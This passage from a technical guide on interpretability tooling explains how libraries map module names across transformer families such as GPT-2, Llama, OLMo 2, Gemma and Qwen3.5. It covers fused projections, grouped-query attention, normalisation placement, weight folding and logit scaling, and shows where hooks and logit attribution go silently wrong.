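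Each parameter can take a list of alternative names, such as `["ffn", "feed_forward"]`, so one configuration can cover several related models. If nnterp can't find a module, it shows a message that names the missing part. nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model* lists fixes for these messages. For example, if the message is "Could not find layers module", the user should set `layers_name`.

Renaming only works when a part of the model has its own module. OPT's MLP doesn't, so nnterp has a setting, `ignore_mlp`, that leaves it out of the standard tree. A bare name can also match more than one module. In OPT, `final_layer_norm` refers to a module in every block as well as the one at the end, so the user should give the full path. Finally, a renaming dictionary can map a standard name to a module that does a different job. nnterp runs some tests at load time to catch this.

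Researchers who prefer plain PyTorch hooks can use the same dictionaries through nnterp's `ModuleAccessor`, which takes an ordinary Hugging Face model and returns its PyTorch modules under the standard names. For researchers who use NNsight directly, nnterp's *NNsight Utils* shows a four-entry dictionary that makes GPT-2 work with nnterp's helper functions, which expect Llama or Gemma names.

### Inference from the configuration and weight names

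A program can also learn a lot about a model from its files. A weight name such as `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` contains a module path and also indicates that the model has a separate query projection. For a model split over several weight files, an index lists all the names:

```python
import json

with open("model.safetensors.index.json") as f:
    names = json.load(f)["weight_map"]

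fused = any("qkv_proj" in name for name in names)
gated = any("gate_proj" in name or "gate_up_proj" in name for name in names)
```

candle-mi, an interpretability library in the programming language Rust, uses this method for models it doesn't recognise. Like the older TransformerLens, it runs models through its own general transformer, so it needs to know the design as well as the paths. candle-mi's *How to Add a New Model Architecture* explains the steps. The library reads sizes such as the number of layers and heads from `config.json`, then works out the layout of attention and the MLP from the weight names. Before it loads any weights, it checks that the expected names exist and suggests the closest match for any that are missing.

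That check matters because the simple code above can give a wrong result when a name is missing. On GPT-2's weights, `fused` would be false even though GPT-2 has a fused projection, because the projection is named `c_attn`, which the code doesn't look for.

Two models in the guide fail. One of them, Pythia 1.4B, fails because its weight names begin with `gpt_neox.layers` instead of `model.layers`. candle-mi recognises the convention and prints the names it found, but version 0.1.3 can't translate them. According to the guide, adding a standard decoder with unusual settings takes about 30 lines of code, but a model with names like GPT-2's needs a custom backend of 500 lines or more. A renaming dictionary would solve the naming part in a few lines.

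The second failure is OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI. The guide attributes this to normalisation names that don't match what the library expects, but one of the names it gives, `input_layernorm`, is the expected one. The more likely cause is that the normalisation in the first OLMo models has no learned weights. The modules exist and a hook can attach to them, but the weight files have no entries for them. The files may also have no `lm_head.weight`, even though the module exists, when a model reuses its embedding table as the output matrix.

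Weight names also give little information about what a module computes. candle-mi treats a normalisation with a bias as LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, and one without a bias as RMSNorm, which doesn't. TransformerLens' adapter page describes the normalisation in Cohere's models as true LayerNorm with no bias, so candle-mi's rule would choose the wrong formula for them. Loading might fail before that, since Cohere's blocks also lack the usual second normalisation. candle-mi needs special rules for Gemma, keyed to the model's name, because the weight names don't show that the model multiplies its embeddings by a constant. A new family with a similar quirk could load without an error and produce wrong outputs.

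Tools that run the original code mostly avoid this last problem because they only need the paths. For these tools, inferring the paths from the files is a quick way to inspect a model before downloading it. A lookup table is still safer for widely used families, and a tool can fall back on pattern matching and prompt the user to confirm the result.

### TransformerBridge's mapping for Llama and GPT-2

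The adapters in TransformerLens show what a complete lookup entry contains. The central part of an adapter is its component mapping, a Python dictionary with one line for each part of the model. The line for Llama's final normalisation is typical:

```python
"ln_final": RMSNormalizationBridge(name="model.norm", config=self.cfg)
```

The key `ln_final` is TransformerLens' standard name. `RMSNormalizationBridge` is a wrapper that adds the hook points suited to this kind of module, and `name` is the path in the Hugging Face model. The full mappings for the two families are as follows, with indented names relative to the part above them:

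| Standard name | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| `rotary_emb` | `model.rotary_emb` | none |
| `pos_embed` | none | `transformer.wpe` |
| `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;`ln1` | `input_layernorm` | `ln_1` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;`attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;`q`, `k`, `v` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | none |
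| &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;`qkv` | none | `c_attn` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;`o` | `o_proj` | `c_proj` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;`ln2` | `post_attention_layernorm` | `ln_2` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;`mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;`gate` | `gate_proj` | none |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;`in` | `up_proj` | `c_fc` |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;`out` | `down_proj` | `c_proj` |
| `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |
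| `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

The `embed` line differs only in its path. The next two lines reflect the models' different ways of encoding position. GPT-2's adapter wraps the model's position vectors in a `PosEmbedBridge`. Llama's adapter has to pass the rotations from `rotary_emb` on to attention, so its mapping also sets `requires_position_embeddings=True` on the attention wrapper.

Both families use the same wrapper for `blocks`. The adapter lists each component inside `blocks` once and reuses that entry for every layer. For `ln1`, `ln2` and `ln_final`, Llama needs the RMSNorm wrapper, while GPT-2 needs the LayerNorm wrapper. The attention wrappers also differ because GPT-2's has to produce separate queries, keys and values from the fused `c_attn`.

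Llama's MLP has a third matrix, `gate`, that GPT-2's lacks, so Llama's adapter uses `GatedMLPBridge` and GPT-2's uses `MLPBridge`. GPT-2 calls the last matrix `c_proj` in both attention and the MLP, so a search for `c_proj` alone would find two matrices in every block, distinguishable only by their parent module.

When a user asks for `blocks.5.attn.o`, the adapter translates the name one piece at a time. On Llama, `blocks` becomes `model.layers`, the number stays the same, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `o` becomes `o_proj`, so the full path is `model.layers.5.self_attn.o_proj`. On GPT-2, the same request becomes `transformer.h.5.attn.c_proj`. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.architecture_adapter module*, `translate_transformer_lens_path` returns this path as text and `get_component` returns the module itself. Both raise an error if the name isn't in the mapping.

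The order of the lines in a mapping doesn't affect the computation. Llama's mapping, for instance, lists both normalisations before attention. The mapping only determines which name a researcher uses for each module, so some mistakes are hard to see. If a developer swapped the paths for `ln1` and `ln2` in Llama, both paths would still exist and lead to modules of the right type. The model would probably still predict correctly with its raw weights, but every experiment on `ln1` would use the wrong module.

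Developers usually start from the adapter of a similar model, but similar models often differ in one or two module names. TransformerLens warns against copying `model.norm` into the adapter for a model that uses `model.final_layernorm`. Apertus is close to Llama, but its normalisation modules are named `attention_layernorm` and `feedforward_layernorm`.

### Nested language models, wrappers and missing modules

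Multimodal models contain a second network with its own layers. In Gemma 3, `model.vision_tower` holds an image encoder, `model.multi_modal_projector` converts the encoder's output to the width of the language model, and `model.language_model` holds the text layers. The image encoder is also a transformer with numbered layers that contain `self_attn` and `mlp` modules, so a script that searches for paths ending in `layers.5.mlp` will find two.

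The pattern-matching function from earlier picks whichever list is longer. This gives the right answer when the language model is deeper than the image encoder, and the wrong one otherwise. It is safer to start the search lower in the tree:

```python
language_model = model.get_submodule("model.language_model")
template = guess_template(language_model)   # "layers.{i}"
```

If a hook is attached to the image encoder instead of the language model, a text-only prompt leaves the cache empty because the encoder never runs. If the prompt includes an image, the hook records activations, but they usually have a different width from the language model's residual stream.

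The text-only version of Gemma 3 doesn't have this extra level. It uses `model.layers`, like Llama, and both nnterp and TransformerLens treat it as a separate class. A multimodal model's configuration may also be nested, with the vocabulary size under `text_config`, so nnterp checks there if it finds nothing at the top level.

Fine-tuning with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training small add-on weights, adds a different kind of nesting. PEFT wraps the original model in two containers, which moves Llama's layer list from `model.layers` to `base_model.model.model.layers`. PyTorch's `DistributedDataParallel` and `torch.compile` also wrap the model, adding the prefixes `module.` and `_orig_mod.` respectively. A lookup table keyed by `type(model).__name__` also fails here, because the outermost class now belongs to the wrapper. Pattern matching works better because it doesn't depend on how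 a path begins.

The simplest solution is to unwrap the model first. PEFT's `get_base_model()` returns the original model with the add-on weights still in place, so the normal paths work and hooks still run when someone calls the wrapped model.

LoRA, the most common method in PEFT, also changes the module tree further down. It replaces a matrix such as `q_proj` with a module that contains the original matrix, as `q_proj.base_layer`, and two small new matrices. A hook on `q_proj` records the fine-tuned queries, while a hook on `q_proj.base_layer` records the output of the original matrix alone. Both outputs have the same shape, so a researcher studying what fine-tuning changed could mix them up without getting an error.

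Some models have no separate MLP module. In OPT and XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, the two MLP matrices, `fc1` and `fc2`, belong directly to the block. The computation is still an ordinary MLP, and hooks on the two matrices can capture its important values. The input to `fc1` is the MLP's input, the input to `fc2` is its hidden activations, and the output of `fc2` is its output. A researcher can remove the MLP's contribution by replacing the output of `fc2` with zeros.

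A tool can offer a uniform `mlp` name here only by creating a container that the original model lacks. TransformerLens does this with `SymbolicBridge`, a component that groups parts without pointing to a module. nnterp's `ignore_mlp` is simpler to implement, but experiments that use the standard MLP name won't run on these models.

### Layer numbers and the hidden_states index

Even with the right path, researchers can disagree about what "layer 6" means. PyTorch counts from zero, so `transformer.h.6` is the seventh block, but "layer 6" could refer to that block's input (the output of the previous block) or its output.

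Transformers adds another numbering system. If the user passes `output_hidden_states=True`, the model returns a tuple called `hidden_states`. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation page for the model, describes it as the output of the embeddings followed by the output of each layer. The smallest GPT-2 therefore returns 13 entries for 12 blocks, and every block's output is one place later than its number suggests:

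| Activation in GPT-2 small | nnterp name | Entry in `hidden_states` |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first block | `layers_input[0]` | 0 |
| Output of the first block | `layers_output[0]` or `layers_input[1]` | 1 |
| Output of the sixth block | `layers_output[5]` or `layers_input[6]` | 6 |
| Output of the last block | `layers_output[11]` | none |
| Output of the final normalisation | `ln_final.output` | 12 |

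The last two rows differ from the documentation. GPT-2 and Llama apply the final normalisation before storing the last entry, so `hidden_states[-1]` isn't the raw output of the last block. A logit lens that normalises every entry will normalise this one twice. To check a new model, a researcher can hook the last block and compare its output with `hidden_states[-1]`.

In GPT-2, the first entry includes the position vectors, whereas the output of `transformer.wte` (which nnterp calls `token_embeddings`) contains only the token embeddings.

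Off-by-one errors are easy to make when someone collects activations with one method and intervenes with another. Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector from `hidden_states[6]` and adds it to the output of `transformer.h.6`. The vector came from the output of block 5, so it is added one block too late. The shapes match, so the code raises no error. The vector will often still have some effect, because each block adds to the residual stream without replacing it, and the researcher may attribute the weaker result to the model.

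### Recording a location so that others can find it

If a paper reports an effect at `transformer.h.5.attn`, that location only works for GPT-2. Murano, the framework by Makou and colleagues, stores locations in a more general form called a Node. A Node contains a layer number and a module name, and can also specify an attention head, a projection and a token position. For example, the Node written as `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of head 3 in layer 5, at the last token.

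Murano runs on nnterp, so it can use the standard name `self_attn` for GPT-2, Llama and the other families that nnterp renames. It also has the aliases `residual`, `attn_out` and `mlp_out`. One step in an experiment can select a set of heads and pass their Nodes to the next step for patching, and the user doesn't have to convert between naming schemes.

A Node is portable across models only if it uses the standard names. Murano stores any other module path exactly as the user wrote it, so a Node that includes `c_attn` remains specific to GPT-2. Murano's operations also differ in which parts of an address they accept. Only `PathPatch`, which tests the route from one component to another, uses the projection field, and only for queries, keys and values at the receiving end. Other operations that accept a target reject that field. `Record` and `Intervene` take the layer and module separately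 instead of a Node. Makou and colleagues note that support also varies by architecture. Their case studies don't measure how much the Node format helps on its own.

When prompts in a batch have different lengths, the tokenizer pads the shorter ones. Hugging Face recommends padding on the right for GPT-2, which makes position −1 of a shorter prompt a padding token, but nnterp's function for next-token probabilities assumes padding on the left. Makou and colleagues avoided the problem in their GPT-2 experiment by using the attention mask, which marks the padding, to find the position of each prompt's last real token.

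Researchers who want others to find the same activation should therefore save, along with the address, the model's exact revision and the Transformers version, which together determine the module tree. It also helps to record the original module path, whether the activation is the module's input or output, and the token's text as well as its position. Someone using a different tool can then find the location even if that tool numbers layers differently.

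The same layer or head number doesn't identify equivalent components in different models. Layer 5 is near the middle of GPT-2 small but early in a 32-block Llama, and head 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in another. A common naming scheme lets researchers run the same test on both models, but they still have to search each model for the heads that perform the function being studied.

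## Mapping the parts inside a block

A correct module path guarantees only that a hook runs at the right module. The tensor the hook receives may contain several quantities, in an order that depends on the model family. The model may also normalise, gate or rescale the tensor before using it. PyTorch seldom raises an error in these cases, because the wrong tensor usually has the right shape.

### How fused projections order their outputs

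Take a toy model with two attention heads of width 2, so the residual stream has width 4. At each position, a fused projection produces 12 numbers: a query, a key and a value for each head. GPT-2 arranges them in three equal parts, with all the queries first, then all the keys, then all the values. GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, groups them by head instead, as TransformerLens describes. CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce, has a third order. If $q_0$ is the query of head 0, the layouts are:

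| Outputs | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $k_0$ | $k_1$ | $v_0$ | $v_1$ |
| GPT-NeoX | $q_0$ | $k_0$ | $v_0$ | $q_1$ | $k_1$ | $v_1$ |
| CodeGen (one head per partition) | $q_0$ | $v_0$ | $k_0$ | $q_1$ | $v_1$ | $k_1$ |

The correct code for the first two families takes the same two steps in opposite orders:

```python
# GPT-2: split into three parts, then into heads
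q, k, v = (t.unflatten(-1, (2, 2)) for t in qkv.chunk(3, dim=-1))

# GPT-NeoX: split into heads, then into three parts
q, k, v = qkv.unflatten(-1, (2, 6)).chunk(3, dim=-1)
```

Both versions return three tensors of shape (batch, position, 2, 2). If a tool runs the GPT-2 version on GPT-NeoX, the shapes stay the same but the contents are wrong:

| Tool's label | Actual content |
|---|---|
| Query, head 0 | $q_0$ |
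| Query, head 1 | $k_0$ |
| Key, head 0 | $v_0$ |
| Key, head 1 | $q_1$ |
| Value, head 0 | $k_1$ |
| Value, head 1 | $v_1$ |

The first and last rows happen to be right for any number of heads, so a developer who inspects only the query of head 0 will find nothing wrong. If the number of heads is even, every key is wrong.

The mistake changes the model's predictions only if the tool recomputes attention from its own split, and a parity test will then catch it. If the tool leaves the split to the model's original code, the predictions stay correct. But a researcher who uses the tool to zero "key, head 0" will actually zero that head's values, and may draw conclusions about which tokens the head attends to from an experiment that changed what it copies from them.

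Grouping by head makes it easier to divide a layer between chips, because one contiguous slice of the matrix contains everything a group of heads needs. Nvidia's training library Megatron-LM has stored the projections in more than one order. A copy of its code at Oak Ridge National Laboratory includes a function that rearranges projections from two other layouts into the head-first one.

CodeGen's order also comes from dividing the work between chips. The projection has several partitions, each holding the queries, values and keys for its share of the heads, in that order. If a tool uses GPT-NeoX's split on the toy CodeGen model, it gets the queries right but swaps the keys and values. The number of partitions also varies within the family. TransformerLens' adapter and one version of the model code on Hugging Face assume four, but Hugging Face's *codegen2-3_7B_P / modeling_codegen.py* sets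 it to eight. If a tool read eight partitions as four, half of its "queries" would be values, and its "values" would be a mixture of keys and queries.

A tool that splits the weights instead of the activations must also account for the matrix's orientation. GPT-2's Conv1D module stores weights as (input, output), while PyTorch's standard `Linear` module stores them as (output, input). A tool therefore has to split GPT-2's `c_attn` by columns and GPT-NeoX's matrix by rows. Splitting along the wrong dimension tends to cause an error because these matrices are not square. The output projection of GPT-2's attention is square, so a tool can use it in the wrong orientation without any warning.

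GPTBigCode, a variant of GPT-2 for code models, also calls its fused projection `c_attn` but needs a different split. According to Hugging Face's *GPTBigCode*, it uses `Linear` and, with ordinary multi-head attention, groups the outputs by head. However, all of its public models use multi-query attention, in which every query head shares a single key and a single value, so the projection produces all the queries, one key and one value. In the toy model these have widths 4, 2 and 2, so splitting the 8 outputs into three equal parts fails. With 16 heads, the output is as wide as 18 heads, which does divide by three, so the same code would wrongly return six heads each of queries, keys and values.

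MLPs can have fused projections too. Llama's MLP computes $W_{\text{down}}(\text{act}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x)$, where act is the nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Phi-3 combines the gate and up matrices into one. The two halves have the same shape, but the nonlinear function applies only to the gate half's output, so swapping them changes the result. InternLM2 keeps the matrices separate but names them `w1` (gate), `w3` (up) and `w2` (down), which makes the gate and up matrices easy to swap by mistake. Mixture-of-experts models may stack the matrices of all their experts in one tensor.

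### A query projection that also contains a gate

Qwen3.5's full-attention layers have a separate `q_proj` that looks like Llama's, but its output is twice as wide as the queries. In vLLM's description of the layout, each head's query is followed by that head's gate. In the toy model the eight outputs would be $q_0, g_0, q_1, g_1$, two numbers each. A tool that takes the first half as the queries gets $q_0$ and $g_0$, so it would label head 0's gate as head 1's query.

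The gate has nothing to do with where the head looks. As Raschka, in *Gated Attention*, explains for the related Qwen3-Next, the model first computes attention as usual, then multiplies the result by the sigmoid of the gate, and only then applies the output projection. If $z_h$ is the ordinary output of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ is that head's slice of the output projection, the head adds

$$a_h = W_O^h\left(\sigma(g_h) \odot z_h\right)$$

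to the attention output. The sigmoid $\sigma$ returns numbers between 0 and 1, so the gate can shrink each entry of $z_h$ almost to nothing. Direct logit attribution that uses $z_h$ alone will therefore overstate heads whose gates are nearly closed. The input to `o_proj` already includes the gate, so it is the safer place to hook.

Patching results are also ambiguous if a researcher replaces the whole output of `q_proj` with activations from another run, because this changes both the queries and the gates. An effect on the prediction could come from the head attending to different tokens or from the gates passing more of the head's output.

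TransformerLens extracts the query half when it processes the weights for analysis. Without that processing, it exposes the gate at a separate hook point, `hook_q_gate`. Other model families may well adopt the design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compares gating variants in 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models and 1.7-billion-parameter dense models, and reports that a sigmoid gate for each head at this point consistently improved performance.

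The linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5 have another fused projection. vLLM's code reads the projection's parts in the order query, key, value and an extra tensor, $z$, and has a separate branch for weights that it must first rearrange into that order.

Even in an ordinary layer, the output of `q_proj` may not be the query that the model compares with the keys. Llama rotates that output first. Qwen3 and OLMo 2 also normalise the queries and keys, so an analysis that only multiplies the query and key weight matrices leaves out a step. The first OLMo models can clamp queries, keys and values to a fixed range. TransformerLens disables this clamp because it conflicts with hooks, on the grounds that values rarely reach the limit. If they did, TransformerLens's outputs would differ from the original model's.

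### Grouped-query attention and head counts

Many newer models have fewer key and value heads than query heads, which saves memory during text generation. In multi-head attention the two numbers are equal, and in multi-query attention there is only one key-value head. Grouped-query attention lies between them. By default, Qwen3.5 has 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads, according to Hugging Face, so each key-value head serves four query heads. With $H$ query heads and $G$ key-value heads, query head $h$ uses key-value head

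$$\kappa(h) = \left\lfloor \frac{hG}{H} \right\rfloor$$

This changes the shapes a tool should expect. The queries, attention scores and head outputs still have $H$ heads, but the keys and values have only $G$. TransformerLens therefore reshapes the query and output matrices using $H$ and the key and value matrices using $G$. If a developer used 16 for all four matrices in Qwen3.5, the reshaping would still run, because the code infers the head width from the other dimensions, but it would cut each real key head into four narrow pieces. The problem might only appear when the tool tried to compare a query with one of those pieces.

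The Transformers library once had a bug of this kind. According to SemanticDiff's *Fix num_heads in _upad_input (#26490)*, the code stored the number of key-value heads in a variable called `num_heads` and then used it to reshape the queries.

Counting heads from matrix widths is also unreliable. In Qwen3.5, `q_proj` is eight times as wide as `k_proj`, but there are only four times as many query heads, because half of `q_proj` produces gates. In Apple's OpenELM models, the head counts change from layer to layer. TransformerLens doesn't provide separate query, key and value hooks for the OpenELM models.

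Model code often copies the keys and values so that each query head has its own set. A function in the code of an MPT model on Hugging Face does this. With four query heads and two key-value heads, the correct order is $k_0, k_0, k_1, k_1$. A tool that repeats the whole list gets $k_0, k_1, k_0, k_1$, which has the right shape but pairs query heads 1 and 2 (counting from 0) with the wrong keys.

Some fused projections store each group's heads together. InternLM2 stores a group's query heads, then their shared key and value, so the same small model would have the order $q_0, q_1, k_0, v_0, q_2, q_3, k_1, v_1$. Neither GPT-2's split nor GPT-NeoX's works on this layout.

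Grouping also affects how to interpret an experiment on one head. If a researcher patches key head 0 in Qwen3.5, the attention patterns of four query heads change together. To change the keys for one query head alone, the tool has to intervene after the copying step, inside the attention calculation. Query heads in the same group also read the same values from each token, so they can differ only in which tokens they attend to and in how the output projection writes the result.

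### Where the model normalises

Llama normalises the input to attention. OLMo 2 normalises the output instead, and Google's Gemma 2 does both:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Llama:} \quad & m_l = r_l + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(r_l)) \\
\text{OLMo 2:} \quad & m_l = r_l + \text{Norm}(\text{Attn}(r_l)) \\
\text{Gemma 2:} \quad & m_l = r_l + \text{Norm}_{\text{post}}(\text{Attn}(\text{Norm}_{\text{pre}}(r_l)))
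\end{aligned}$$

The MLP follows the same pattern in each family. The names of the modules don't make the difference clear:

| Module | Llama | OLMo 2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `input_layernorm` | Attention input | none | Attention input |
| `post_attention_layernorm` | MLP input | Attention output | Attention output |
| `pre_feedforward_layernorm` | none | none | MLP input |
| `post_feedforward_layernorm` | none | MLP output | MLP output |

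In Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the halfway stream $m_l$. The forward code in vLLM shows that in OLMo 2, the module with the same name normalizes the attention output before the model adds it to $r_l$. A pre-hook on this module therefore reads $m_l$ in Llama but only the attention output in OLMo 2. A forward hook records the MLP's input in Llama but attention's contribution to the stream in OLMo 2.

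The meaning of `post_attention_layernorm` changed even within the OLMo family. In the first OLMo, it works like Llama's. According to SemanticDiff's *Add OLMo November 2024 (#34551)*, the developers who added OLMo 2 to Transformers renamed its normalisation modules to describe their operations better. The new names make sense for OLMo 2 by itself, but the change gave an existing name a second meaning.

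A tool's standard names can also hide differences in where models apply normalisation. TransformerLens generally describes `ln1` as the normalisation before attention, but its OLMo 2 adapter maps `ln1` to `post_attention_layernorm`. Replacing the output of `ln1` therefore changes the input to attention in Llama but the output of attention in OLMo 2.

The position of the normalisation matters most for direct logit attribution. If $x_c$ are the contributions that add up to the final residual stream, and the final normalisation is RMSNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

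$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c \frac{u_t \cdot (g \odot x_c)}{\text{rms}(r)}$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix, $g$ is the learned gain of the final normalisation and $\text{rms}(r)$ is the root mean square of the whole final stream. For this sum to be correct, each $x_c$ must be exactly what the model added to the stream. In Llama that is the output of `self_attn`. In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 it is the output of `post_attention_layernorm`, and a tool that uses `self_attn` will give contributions that don't add up to the logit.

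To divide the OLMo 2 attention contribution between heads, a tool has to save $\text{rms}(a)$, the root mean square of the combined attention output $a$. Head $h$ contributes $g \odot a_h / \text{rms}(a)$, where $g$ is now the gain of the normalisation after attention. Removing one head also changes $\text{rms}(a)$, which rescales what the other heads contribute. An ablation can therefore give a different result from the attribution even if both are correct.

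Interventions on `self_attn` behave differently as well. Doubling its output in OLMo 2 has almost no effect because the normalisation that follows cancels the change. Adding a steering vector to that output can turn attention's contribution towards the vector, but increasing the vector's strength beyond a certain point has little further effect. The logit lens avoids these problems because it starts from the stream after the normalised output has been added.

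### Folding a normalisation into the next matrix

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the vector and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When a linear map $W$ comes next, the gain can move into the matrix:

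$$W(g \odot \hat{x}) = W\,\text{diag}(g)\,\hat{x} = W'\hat{x}, \qquad W'_{ij} = W_{ij}\,g_j$$

Folding therefore multiplies column $j$ of the matrix by gain $j$ and sets the gain in the normalisation to 1. For example, if $g = (2, 0.5)$ and $W$ has the single row $(3, 4)$, the folded row is $(6, 2)$. For $\hat{x} = (1, 1)$, the original matrix with the gain and the folded matrix without it both give 8.

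LayerNorm also has a bias $b$ in most models. The extra term $Wb$ doesn't depend on the input, so a tool can add it to the linear map's bias, or use it as the bias if the map has none.

Folding the gain into the weights lets a researcher study $W'$ without tracking the gain separately. Older direct logit attribution code often relies on this folding. It multiplies each contribution by the output matrix and divides by the size of the stream, which is correct only if that matrix already includes the final gain. On raw weights, the code leaves out $g$ and can rank tokens in the wrong order. In the logit lens, using a folded output matrix with the original final normalisation applies the gain twice.

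Each gain must be folded into every matrix that takes the normalisation's output as input. In Llama, the first gain goes into the query, key and value matrices, and the second goes into the MLP's gate and up matrices. According to TransformerLens, its standard folding routine would skip InternLM2's attention without warning, because the routine looks for separate query, key and value weights and InternLM2 fuses them. The library has a special routine for InternLM2 and another for Phi-3.

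Gemma stores its gains in a different form. Its normalisation multiplies by $1 + w$, where $w$ is the stored weight:

$$\text{RMSNorm}_{\text{Gemma}}(x) = (1 + w) \odot \hat{x}, \qquad W' = W\,\text{diag}(1 + w)$$

Gemma's RMSNorm scales by $1 + w$, so a tool that folds in only $w$ will get a matrix that is close to zero wherever $w$ is small. After folding, the tool must reset the stored weight to 0, not 1, because a stored 1 would make the normalisation double everything that passes through it. The same convention appears outside Google's models. For example, vLLM uses Gemma's RMSNorm for the queries and keys of Qwen3.5.

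OLMo 2 applies the gain after the sublayer, so no following matrix can absorb it. The model adds $g \odot \hat{a}$ to $r_l$, and the next matrix takes the sum as input. If a tool multiplied that matrix by $g$, the gain would also scale $r_l$.

Moving the gain backwards into attention's output projection doesn't work either. With $a = W_O z$, replacing $W_O$ by $\text{diag}(g)\,W_O$ and setting the gain to 1 gives

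$$\frac{g \odot a}{\text{rms}(g \odot a)} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{g \odot a}{\text{rms}(a)}$$

The two vectors point in the same direction but have different lengths. For $a = (3, 4)$ and $g = (2, 1)$, the correct result is about $(1.70, 1.13)$, and the folded version gives $(1.18, 0.78)$. The ratio of their lengths depends on $a$, which changes from token to token, so no constant can correct it. Direct logit attribution on a model folded this way would overstate or understate attention's contribution relative to the rest of the stream. OLMo 2's final normalisation still comes just before the output matrix, so a tool can fold that one as usual.

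Centring, the other default step in the old TransformerLens, removes the mean from everything the model writes to the residual stream. This doesn't affect the predictions of GPT-2, whose LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, but it would change those of Llama, which uses RMSNorm.

### Parallel attention and MLP

In GPT-J and in Cohere's models, attention and the MLP run side by side on the same normalised input:

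$$r_{l+1} = r_l + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(r_l)) + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(r_l))$$

The MLP doesn't receive the output of attention in the same block, so there is no halfway stream $m_l$. A tool can still add $r_l$ and the attention output together and store the result under the usual name, but no part of the model takes that vector as input. If a researcher applies the logit lens to it, the top token may change after attention and again after the MLP, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the MLP used attention's output. Patching the path from a head to the MLP in its own block will show no effect, because that path doesn't exist.

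Direct logit attribution still works, since the block's output is still a sum. But a tool that folds weights has to fold the shared gain into the matrices of both attention and the MLP before resetting it. If the tool folds the gain only into attention, resetting it removes the gain from the MLP's computation.

In its parallel form, GPT-NeoX has two separate normalisations, one of which is again called `post_attention_layernorm`. As in Llama, this module normalises the MLP's input, but it takes $r_l$ instead of $m_l$. In both GPT-NeoX and StableLM, the setting `use_parallel_residual` switches between the parallel and sequential forms, so a tool has to check the configuration as well as the class name.

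After running attention and the MLP, Falcon's code adds the attention output to the MLP output in place, overwriting the tensor that the MLP returned. A hook that stored a reference to this tensor without copying it will end up with the sum of the two outputs. Direct logit attribution would then count attention twice, once under its own name and once as part of the MLP. TransformerLens replaces the in-place operation with an ordinary addition, and users of plain hooks can avoid the problem by calling `.clone()` on the tensor before saving it.

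### Scaling and capping factors

Some models scale or limit values in steps that have no module of their own. Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of the model's width, which is a factor of 48 for the smallest Gemma 2 (width 2,304). If a tool reads the embedding straight from the table, direct logit attribution will make its contribution 48 times too small. The logit lens at the embedding layer barely changes, because the final normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, which cancels a constant factor. A developer who tests only the lens at that layer could miss the error.

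A hook on the embedding module may miss the scaling. XGLM applies the same factor inside the module, so a hook captures the scaled vector. Gemma 2's code in version 4 of Transformers applied it after the module returned, so a hook there captured the unscaled vector. Reading the input to the first block is safer. A tool that puts the factor into the embedding weights must also check whether the model reuses the embedding table as its output matrix. If it does, the tool needs a separate copy, or it will also multiply all the logits by 48.

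IBM's Granite models have several multipliers, including one that scales the outputs of attention and the MLP before the model adds them to the residual stream. The module outputs don't include this factor, so direct logit attribution from them will give the attention layers and MLPs the wrong weight relative to the embedding unless the tool applies the multiplier itself.

Cohere's models multiply the logits by a constant, which is 1/16 by default. A logit lens that leaves this factor out ranks the tokens correctly but makes the model look far too confident. If two tokens have unscaled logits that differ by 8, the lens would make the first about 3,000 times as likely as the second. The correct difference is 0.5, which makes it about 1.6 times as likely. Leaving the factor out of direct logit attribution makes every contribution 16 times too large, although the proportions between them are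 right. TransformerLens folds the factor into its copy of the output matrix, so code that applies the factor again would make the logits 16 times too small.

Gemma 2 limits its logits with a smooth cap:

$$\text{logit}' = 30 \tanh\left(\frac{\text{logit}}{30}\right)$$

The cap keeps the order of the tokens but compresses large values. Logits of 40 and 30 become about 26.1 and 22.8, so the difference falls from 10 to 3.3. A logit lens that omits the cap would give the first token about 22,000 times the probability of the second, when the correct ratio is about 26.

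Direct logit attribution has a deeper problem with capping, because the cap isn't linear. Components' contributions still add up to the logit before the cap, but not to the capped logit that the model returns. Near a raw logit of 40, a component that adds 1 raises the capped logit by only about 0.24. It is therefore best to attribute the uncapped logit, which a hook on `lm_head` can record, and to say so when reporting the result. Centring the output matrix is also unsafe, because it subtracts the same amount from every logit at a position, which normally leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change them if a cap follows.

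Gemma 2 also caps its attention scores, at 50. A tool that reconstructs attention weights from queries and keys has to apply this cap before the softmax.

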